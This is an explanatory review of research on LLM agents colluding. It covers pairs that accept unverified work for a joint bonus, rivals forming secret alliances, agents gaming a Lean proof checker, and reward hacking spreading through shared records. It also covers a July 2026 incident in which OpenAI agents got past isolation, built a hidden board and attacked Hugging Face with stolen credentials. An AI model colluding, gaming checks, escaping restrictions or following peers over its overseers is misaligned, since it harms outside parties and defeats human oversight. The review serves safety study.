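Press accounts put collusion at 94% of sequences across ten models. *PROVE* gives 93.6%, and its recalculation from the transcripts that Shi and colleagues published reproduced their main table exactly. A sequence counts as collusion if both agents accepted without the log at least once. Rzeczpospolita reports that this happened in 66% of all episodes and became the pair's normal practice in 79% of sequences.

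The models colluded at very different rates. On ten of the sequences, Gemini 3.7 Flash colluded in 85% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 in 82%, GPT-5.6 Luna in 49% and Gemma 4 31B in 14%. Yet the ten models had similar success rates on the tasks themselves, between 82% and 91.5%, so their incentives to collude were similar.

The agents could have followed their instructions by rejecting every time. Their prompt, which *Sticky Collusion* reproduces, asked them to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy", so they did not have to break one instruction to follow another.

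### Three routes to the same verdict

Shi and colleagues found that pairs came to collude in three ways, according to Rzeczpospolita. Some pairs negotiated openly and agreed that both would accept because the log couldn't fit, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did in 90% of its trials. In others, one agent risked accepting and its partner relaxed its standards after the bonus arrived, which GPT-5.6 Luna did more often (62.5%). In the rest, both agents decided to ignore the rule without discussing it, as Claude Opus 4.6 mostly did (68%).

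The silent cases barely fit the usual meaning of collusion, because both agents may accept without either considering what the other will do. Two copies of a model that receive the same feedback may well reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

The agents' private notes show how they came to break the rule. An agent that obeys the rule learns after most episodes that its verdict was wrong, because its partner's work was usually correct. *PROVE* reports that in the published transcripts, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a note loosening the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 97.2% and zero.

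When Shi and colleagues changed the reward so that agents earned it merely for accepting, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. (The 85% given above for this model covers only ten sequences.) An agent seeking only points would have accepted every time. The newspaper concludes that the model broke the rule only when it could justify doing so by the higher aim of judging the work correctly. This explanation may not hold for every model, since an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B wrote that it would accept to maximise its gain.

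### Loyalty or a looser reading of the rule

If the agents had become loyal to their partners, they should have treated a new partner more strictly. *Sticky Collusion* tests this with three models in a shorter version of the game. The researcher let pairs start colluding, then stopped the bonus or replaced one agent with a copy that had no memory of the game.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
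|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with collusion, bonus never offered | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Episodes with collusion, bonus continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Episodes with collusion after agents learn that the bonus has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Newcomer's unverified work that the experienced agent accepts, bonus stopped | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Experienced agent's unverified work that the newcomer accepts, bonus stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

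Once the bonus had led the agents to collude, they continued without it. They were equally lenient with newcomers. In most of these runs the agents weren't told that their partner had been replaced, but in a separate test GPT-6 Luna agents learned that their partner was new and still accepted 73% of its work. Gemini agents accepted less from a newcomer than from their old partner. They hadn't been told of the change, however, and the newcomer's insistence on the rule probably explains the drop better than loyalty does.

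In another test, with the channel repaired, the researcher told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, far less often than agents determined to protect their partners would have. They had apparently come to believe that a summary was good enough evidence when no log was available. The joint bonus led pairs to break their user's rule together, but there was little sign that they favoured each other.

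### Collusion between rivals

Agents can also collude without a joint bonus. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) put four agents at a time into games where each played for its own score. One game, Liar's Bar, rewards bluffing. In the other, Cleanup, players compete for apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The researchers offered an agent a secret advantage to share with one partner, either a private channel or strategic hints, and said it was unfair to the other players. Both agents could refuse, whereas Nakamura and colleagues had simply given agents a private channel.

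Ten of the 12 models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models showed the same pattern. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%. A model that refuses an offer labelled unfair may therefore accept the same offer without the label.

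GPT-4.1 almost never formed an alliance after accepting a hint, because it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude refused every invitation.

In Liar's Bar, agents with a private channel promised not to challenge each other's bluffs. They challenged in 31% of cases, down from 98%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. The hints produced a similar change, but they told the agents to spare their partners, so only the results from the channel are evidence of what agents worked out for themselves. The researchers tested play only with four small models. Because bluffing is part of Liar's Bar, some models may have treated a secret alliance as another legitimate move.

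Each ally gained points for itself, so self-interest is enough to explain these alliances. Some agents may still form a group even when a developer gives them individual rewards to prevent it.

### Copies that took opposite sides

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes agents that opposed rule-breaking. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that displayed every successful submission. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and threatened offenders with "zero credit".

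In *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026), the researchers told the agents to collaborate but gave credit individually. The first agent to get a proof past the automatic checker received the credit, and the problem then left the pool. The agents therefore had no shared reward, and a slow agent risked losing a problem to a faster one.

In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. One agent then found that it could redefine the symbols in a problem so that the statement became trivially true, and the checker accepted the result. Other agents learned the method from the library and from messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems. Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of the 100 agents:

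| Group | Share | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the instructions and used the exploit |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

More than three in five of the agents that knew about the exploit opposed it. Some of the agents that took it up had seen their peers succeed with it and concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. Others had tried to compete honestly but kept losing problems to agents that cheated.

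One whistleblower warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Another confirmed that the exploit worked, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and quit, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. A third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. It also guessed that the researchers had planted the problems to test for cheating, so its conduct may not show what it would do in work it believed to be real. Some converts reported the flaw while exploiting it, so the whistleblowers and the cheats overlapped.

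All 100 agents had the same weights and core instructions, tbreak reports, but differed in their randomly assigned mathematical personas and their experiences during the run. Similar experiences could lead to opposite responses. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that one whistleblower discovered the fraud after losing a hard problem, while some converts began cheating after similar losses. The split also appeared in other runs. It qualifies the Cooperative AI Foundation's warning that when one copy misbehaves, others are likely to follow, because some copies in DeepMind's group did follow but more objected.

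### Open channels and graduated sanctions

Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the checker would not be enough, because agents would find new flaws faster than people could fix them. They also do not favour cutting off communication, because the library and messages that spread the exploit also allowed honest agents to discover it and organise against it. Agents without official channels may build hidden ones, as OpenAI's agents did before the July attack. The researchers therefore want developers to provide channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored" (quoted in The Indian Express).

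Their other proposals draw on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources. The library was such a resource, and fraudulent proofs polluted it for everyone. The proposals include graduated sanctions, which start small and become harsher for repeated or serious offences, and collective-choice rules, which give members a say in making the rules.

The whistleblowers failed. They could not delete a false proof, block a cheat, reopen a problem or impose a penalty, and nobody read their complaints during the run. Paglieri and colleagues call this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", according to tbreak. That is a fair reading of the agents' behaviour, but the experiment did not test whether agents would use such powers well. Sanctions that began gently would have had to escalate within minutes, and most of the group never knew about the cheating. Cheats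 could also use the same powers against honest agents, and a pair that has agreed to ignore a rule has no honest member to enforce it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested parts of the proposal, without a joint bonus or further training. Agents solved programming problems that each included a faulty test. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

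Marking cheats as rejected did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. In another test, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. For agents policing a shared library, being able to remove a fraudulent proof is therefore likely to matter more than being able to mark it as false.

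Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, particularly before the system had approved the cheat. When the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. DeepMind's whistleblowers faced this harder situation, because every fraudulent proof in the library had already passed the checker. But most of Vaid's detailed results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

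### Who gains from exposing a cheat

The form of the reward affects whether an agent has a reason to expose rule-breaking at all.

| Experiment | Who gains from the misconduct | What exposing it would do for an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a joint bonus | Both agents | Lower its own bonus |
| Rival players | The two allies | Help it, but it doesn't know about the alliance |
| DeepMind's agents | Whoever submits first | Give it another chance at the lost problems |

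DeepMind's experiment doesn't show that agents would police one another under a shared reward. The agent that quit gave up any chance of further credit, and the whistleblowers may have cared about honest mathematics, but the whistleblowers also had a grievance because the agents were competing. If the researchers had credited the whole group for every accepted proof, exposing the fraud would have lowered every agent's score, including the whistleblower's.

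Casheekar and Tangirala trained small neural networks on a team reward. Their agents witness tasks that may be unsafe. Any witness can stop a task by reporting it, but the team earns points only for completed tasks. Random audits penalize agents that don't report unsafe tasks, even if another agent does.

Suppose four agents witness one unsafe task worth 1 point, and each silent agent pays 0.375 in fines on average.

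| Agents that report | Points from the task | Expected fines | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.125 | −1.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best if everyone reports, but the first agent to report makes the team worse off. Training adjusts behaviour in small steps, so it can push a silent team back towards silence. Silence is particularly hard to unlearn when the agents are copies that share one policy but decide independently. In that case, if every task has k witnesses, a silent team reliably learns to report only once the total expected fines exceed k times the value of the tasks. In the example, the fines would have to exceed 4, although reporting is already the best policy once they exceed 1.

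Casheekar and Tangirala took teams that had learned to stay silent and continued training them with audits. They counted a run as successful if the team stopped nearly all unsafe tasks and still completed at least 90% of the legitimate ones. When agents shared one network and decided independently, none of 48 runs succeeded, but all 48 succeeded when a single random draw decided for every agent at once. Copies of a language model are probably closer to the independent case, given how DeepMind's agents split. Giving the witnesses of each task separate networks reduced completed unsafe tasks by 34 percentage points compared with shuffled groups of the same sizes, but only 9 of 48 runs succeeded.

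These agents made a single choice in a simple game and exchanged no messages. Still, the result gives one possible reason why reporting to overseers declined in Zarov and colleagues' trained organisations.

Training can also strengthen policing if the reward counts the right thing. *PROVE* returns to Shi and colleagues' checking game and trains Qwen3.6-27B with a reward based on evidence:

| | Accept | Reject |
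|---|---|---|
| Log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

The reward is partly shared. An agent's verdict is rewarded with that agent's own score, but a message is rewarded with the average of both agents' scores, because it affects what both can verify. Throughout training, the agents still saw the old bonus in the game, which favoured breaking the rule.

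After 192 practice games, collusion on new sequences fell from 65% of episodes to 1%, while task success hardly changed (87.0% before and 86.5% after). A trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. The untrained partner kept breaking the rule about as often as before. The method needs an automatic way to tell whether an agent had the required evidence. In this game a program could compare the log with the messages, but many rules that agents work under have no such test.

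## The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, a group of agents far larger than DeepMind's hundred formed at OpenAI without anyone planning it. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and intended each to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them shared a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. The agents got past the restrictions meant to keep them apart and off the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

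Each agent had its own task, and the tests offered no joint bonus. It is unclear whether the models' earlier team training used a shared reward, so the incident shows how a large group of agents behaved but can't be used to isolate the effect of a shared reward.

### A problem in common

Most of the agents on the board were stuck. In an ExploitGym task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, but some of the flaws don't make this possible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The figure would have been about 22% if agents had been equally likely to use the board whatever their task.

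The agents soon worked out what the hidden data was. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to reject any answer that an agent hadn't obtained in the intended way. They began looking for a general way to fool the scorer, which would have helped all of them. They attacked Hugging Face because they hoped to find information about the scorer there. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents obtained their answers, so they could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

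Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. When the attack began on 11 July, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours took part, though some may have taken part only briefly.

### Coordinators, holds and vetoes

OpenAI had not put any agent in charge. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget (the amount of work OpenAI allowed it) asked for its notes. The first agent handed over a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer became the main coordinator of the search for a way to fool the scorer. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and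 colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Other coordinators took over during the attack and gave agents separate "lanes" to work in. Agents also offered their expertise in exchange for help elsewhere, according to OpenAI.

The agents developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan or GO to approve one, and some files had a recognised owner. When one of these files disappeared and its owner did not respond, a teammate with a spare copy hesitated to replace it because only the owner was supposed to change it. The teammate checked how the group had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected, and the owner later thanked it.

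These rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then treated their silence as consent. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI reproduces a complaint from an agent after a peer blocked its queue and ignored requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who had written a message. At least one of them still acted on a signature without checking it.

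Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. This supports the claim that such agents can coordinate. But the agents found no general way to fool the scorer in the period the investigators studied. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and they had no comparison group of agents without team training.

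### Sacrifices for the "collective"

Some of the group's experiments put an agent's own task at risk and could only help other agents. In one kind, an agent tried to shut down the program it had been told to attack, with no way to restore it if the experiment failed. In another, an agent arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running.

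The main coordinator told some agents to act as recruiters. They looked for agents that had little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer ran a test that might permanently crash its system. It promised to report back but never did, and within ten minutes other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Recruiters could be insistent. When an agent known as KAM1196A agreed to an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours, another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the information would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go". It appears to have decided to go ahead, although Wijk and colleagues are not certain.

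The argument that KAM1196A had nothing to lose depended on the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had seen the answer to its task. Agents that had seen the answer called themselves "poisoned". One such agent still had a very large budget when others told it to sacrifice its run. It hesitated, then decided that the sacrifice was rational because its utility was "maybe already near zero".

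An agent that believes it will fail anyway gives up very little by sacrificing itself, so a sacrifice by a "poisoned" agent is weak evidence of strong concern for the group. As an invented example, suppose an experiment would cause the agent running it to fail but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, so that three more of them pass on average. An agent with a 5% chance of passing will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than about 2% of its own (0.05/3). For an agent with a 90% chance, the threshold is 30%.

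Agent 49903, which had more to lose, behaved differently. It had first proposed the experiments that would report on the scorer after an agent stopped running. As its own deadline approached, it was more than 90% confident in its answer and thought a version of the experiment carried a risk of over 10%. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer. A single case can't establish a pattern, but this is what one would expect from agents that help their peers when helping carries little risk to themselves.

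Other agents helped with no apparent benefit to themselves. They usually shared discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Several that volunteered for the experiments on the scorer recognised that they would never see the results, and one described its contribution as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly. This help is better evidence of cohesion than the sacrifices of agents that expected to fail, though much of it took little effort.

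### Few objections and no reports to humans

The agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked for the board's consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A peer vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed. That peer appears to have been the agent that had found the credentials used in the attack. The group's rules could therefore restrain an agent even when the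 agent enforcing them was breaking into a company's systems.

No agent alerted a human, though a search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and others thought they had no way to contact anyone but did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. DeepMind's whistleblowers, by contrast, had filed bug reports and appealed to the organisers.

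The agents acted against outsiders and against OpenAI's wishes, but there is little evidence that they kept quiet out of loyalty to one another. Wijk and colleagues don't list a wish to protect peers among the reasons for the agents' silence. The researchers also found little reasoning by the agents about hiding from people. The agents aimed most of their concealment at the scorer they imagined and at automated security checks.

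### What the agents hoped to gain

The investigators had a language model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that the group could use | 66 |
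| Exploring for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

The model also classified each agent's main reason for joining the attack. For about 60% it was the scorer, and for about 30% it was solutions or records of other attempts. At most about one agent in ten joined mainly for some other reason, possibly to help peers. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels closely. The table covers only the decision to join, so it doesn't show why agents volunteered for risky experiments.

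The agents' common goal can explain most of the participation. An agent with an impossible task stood to gain from any method that worked for everyone, and it could not develop one alone. But the common goal doesn't explain why an agent would risk its own submission for information that would arrive only after it had stopped running.

### Copies, instructions and training

Nearly all the agents were copies of one internal research model, and most of the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The first request on the board was a short string of abbreviations that would have meant little to most readers, yet other agents responded quickly. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents shared a context because they were working on similar tasks and ran on the same or a similar model. Two agents also appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart, before others copied the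 idea. Shared weights may have made coordination easier, but they did not prevent agents from overwriting one another's work, and they don't explain why an agent would make a sacrifice for a copy.

Agents may also have treated messages from peers as instructions. A quarter of the 100 agents cited an assignment, and KAM1196A's first reason for volunteering was that it should "obey collective". During the attack, one coordinator asked the swarm to hold, and OpenAI quotes an agent that decided to wait and "ask permission". In another case, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and a peer then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. An agent that follows such messages may appear devoted to the group when it is only obedient, as one would expect from Redwood Research's argument about training subagents.

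OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the attack: cheating to earn a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. Most of OpenAI's training and test settings keep agents apart, but in some the model can delegate work to other agents, which can then exchange messages. OpenAI believes that agents generalised from this training to settings where they had no permission to communicate. Unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI designed that model partly to "advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop. This fits Brown's description of agents training together, but OpenAI has not published an experiment that compares the model with a version trained without other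 agents.

Training could also have taught agents to communicate even if their rewards were entirely individual. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that left a note in May asking others for a missing file, during a training run that was not supposed to allow messages. Such notes grew into a message board, and the main model was trained while that earlier board existed. An agent that found a useful answer there could earn a higher score, and training would then reinforce looking for message boards and asking for help.

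Individual rewards are a weaker explanation for why agents answered such requests, because an answer raises another agent's score. Under a method like GRPO, helping another attempt at the same task would lower the helper's own advantage. Training might still reinforce helping by accident, when an agent that had helped others also succeeded at its own task. A shared reward would directly reinforce both asking and answering. Agents might also have learned to return favours, or picked up habits of teamwork from human text.

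These explanations can all be partly true. They differ in whom they predict an agent would help:

| Explanation | A copy whose success brings the helper no benefit | An unfamiliar model that needs the same help |
|---|---|---|
| A common goal | No | No, unless it can help in return |
| Concern for copies of itself | Yes | No |
| Treating messages as instructions | Yes, if it asks | Yes, if it asks |
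| A general readiness to help, learned in team training | Yes | Yes |
| Favouritism towards its training group | Yes, if the copy belongs to the group | No |

Some agents on the board helped others when they could not benefit, which is evidence against a common goal being the only explanation. Their behaviour doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, because nearly everyone an agent met on the board was a copy of the same model, and no one tested how it would respond to an equivalent request from a stranger. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't provide that test, because the company had not asked the agents for help and its systems were a source of information to them.

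### What the investigation could not examine

OpenAI kept the investigation from covering how the behaviour arose in training, and it redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues could not run that model themselves, so they could not test how changing its instructions, its peers or its stake in a task affected its behaviour. They could read the agents' written reasoning, but an agent's stated reason for an action may not be what caused it.

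Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for more than 95% of the activity on the board, though some parts were missing. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, far too little time to read the material themselves, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that some of the attacking agents also ran on, to analyse it. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that it may have made the group look better coordinated or better intentioned than it was. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule that out. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report and limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so many of the published examples are paraphrases.

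These limits affect some findings more than others. The number of messages and the existence of holds, vetoes and handovers can be checked against the board itself, but estimates of how many agents acted out of concern for their peers depend much more on the analysing model's judgement.

OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and restricted its researchers' access to it, so the company would have to restore access before anyone could run a new experiment. The existing records might still allow a partial test of favouritism. Of the 1,196 transcripts in the largest set, 122 came from GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest from the main model, and investigators could trace nearly every message to its author. They could compare how often the main model's agents answered similar requests from other copies of that model and from Sol. A difference would be hard to interpret unless the agents could tell which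 model had written a request. The two models may also have shared much of their training.
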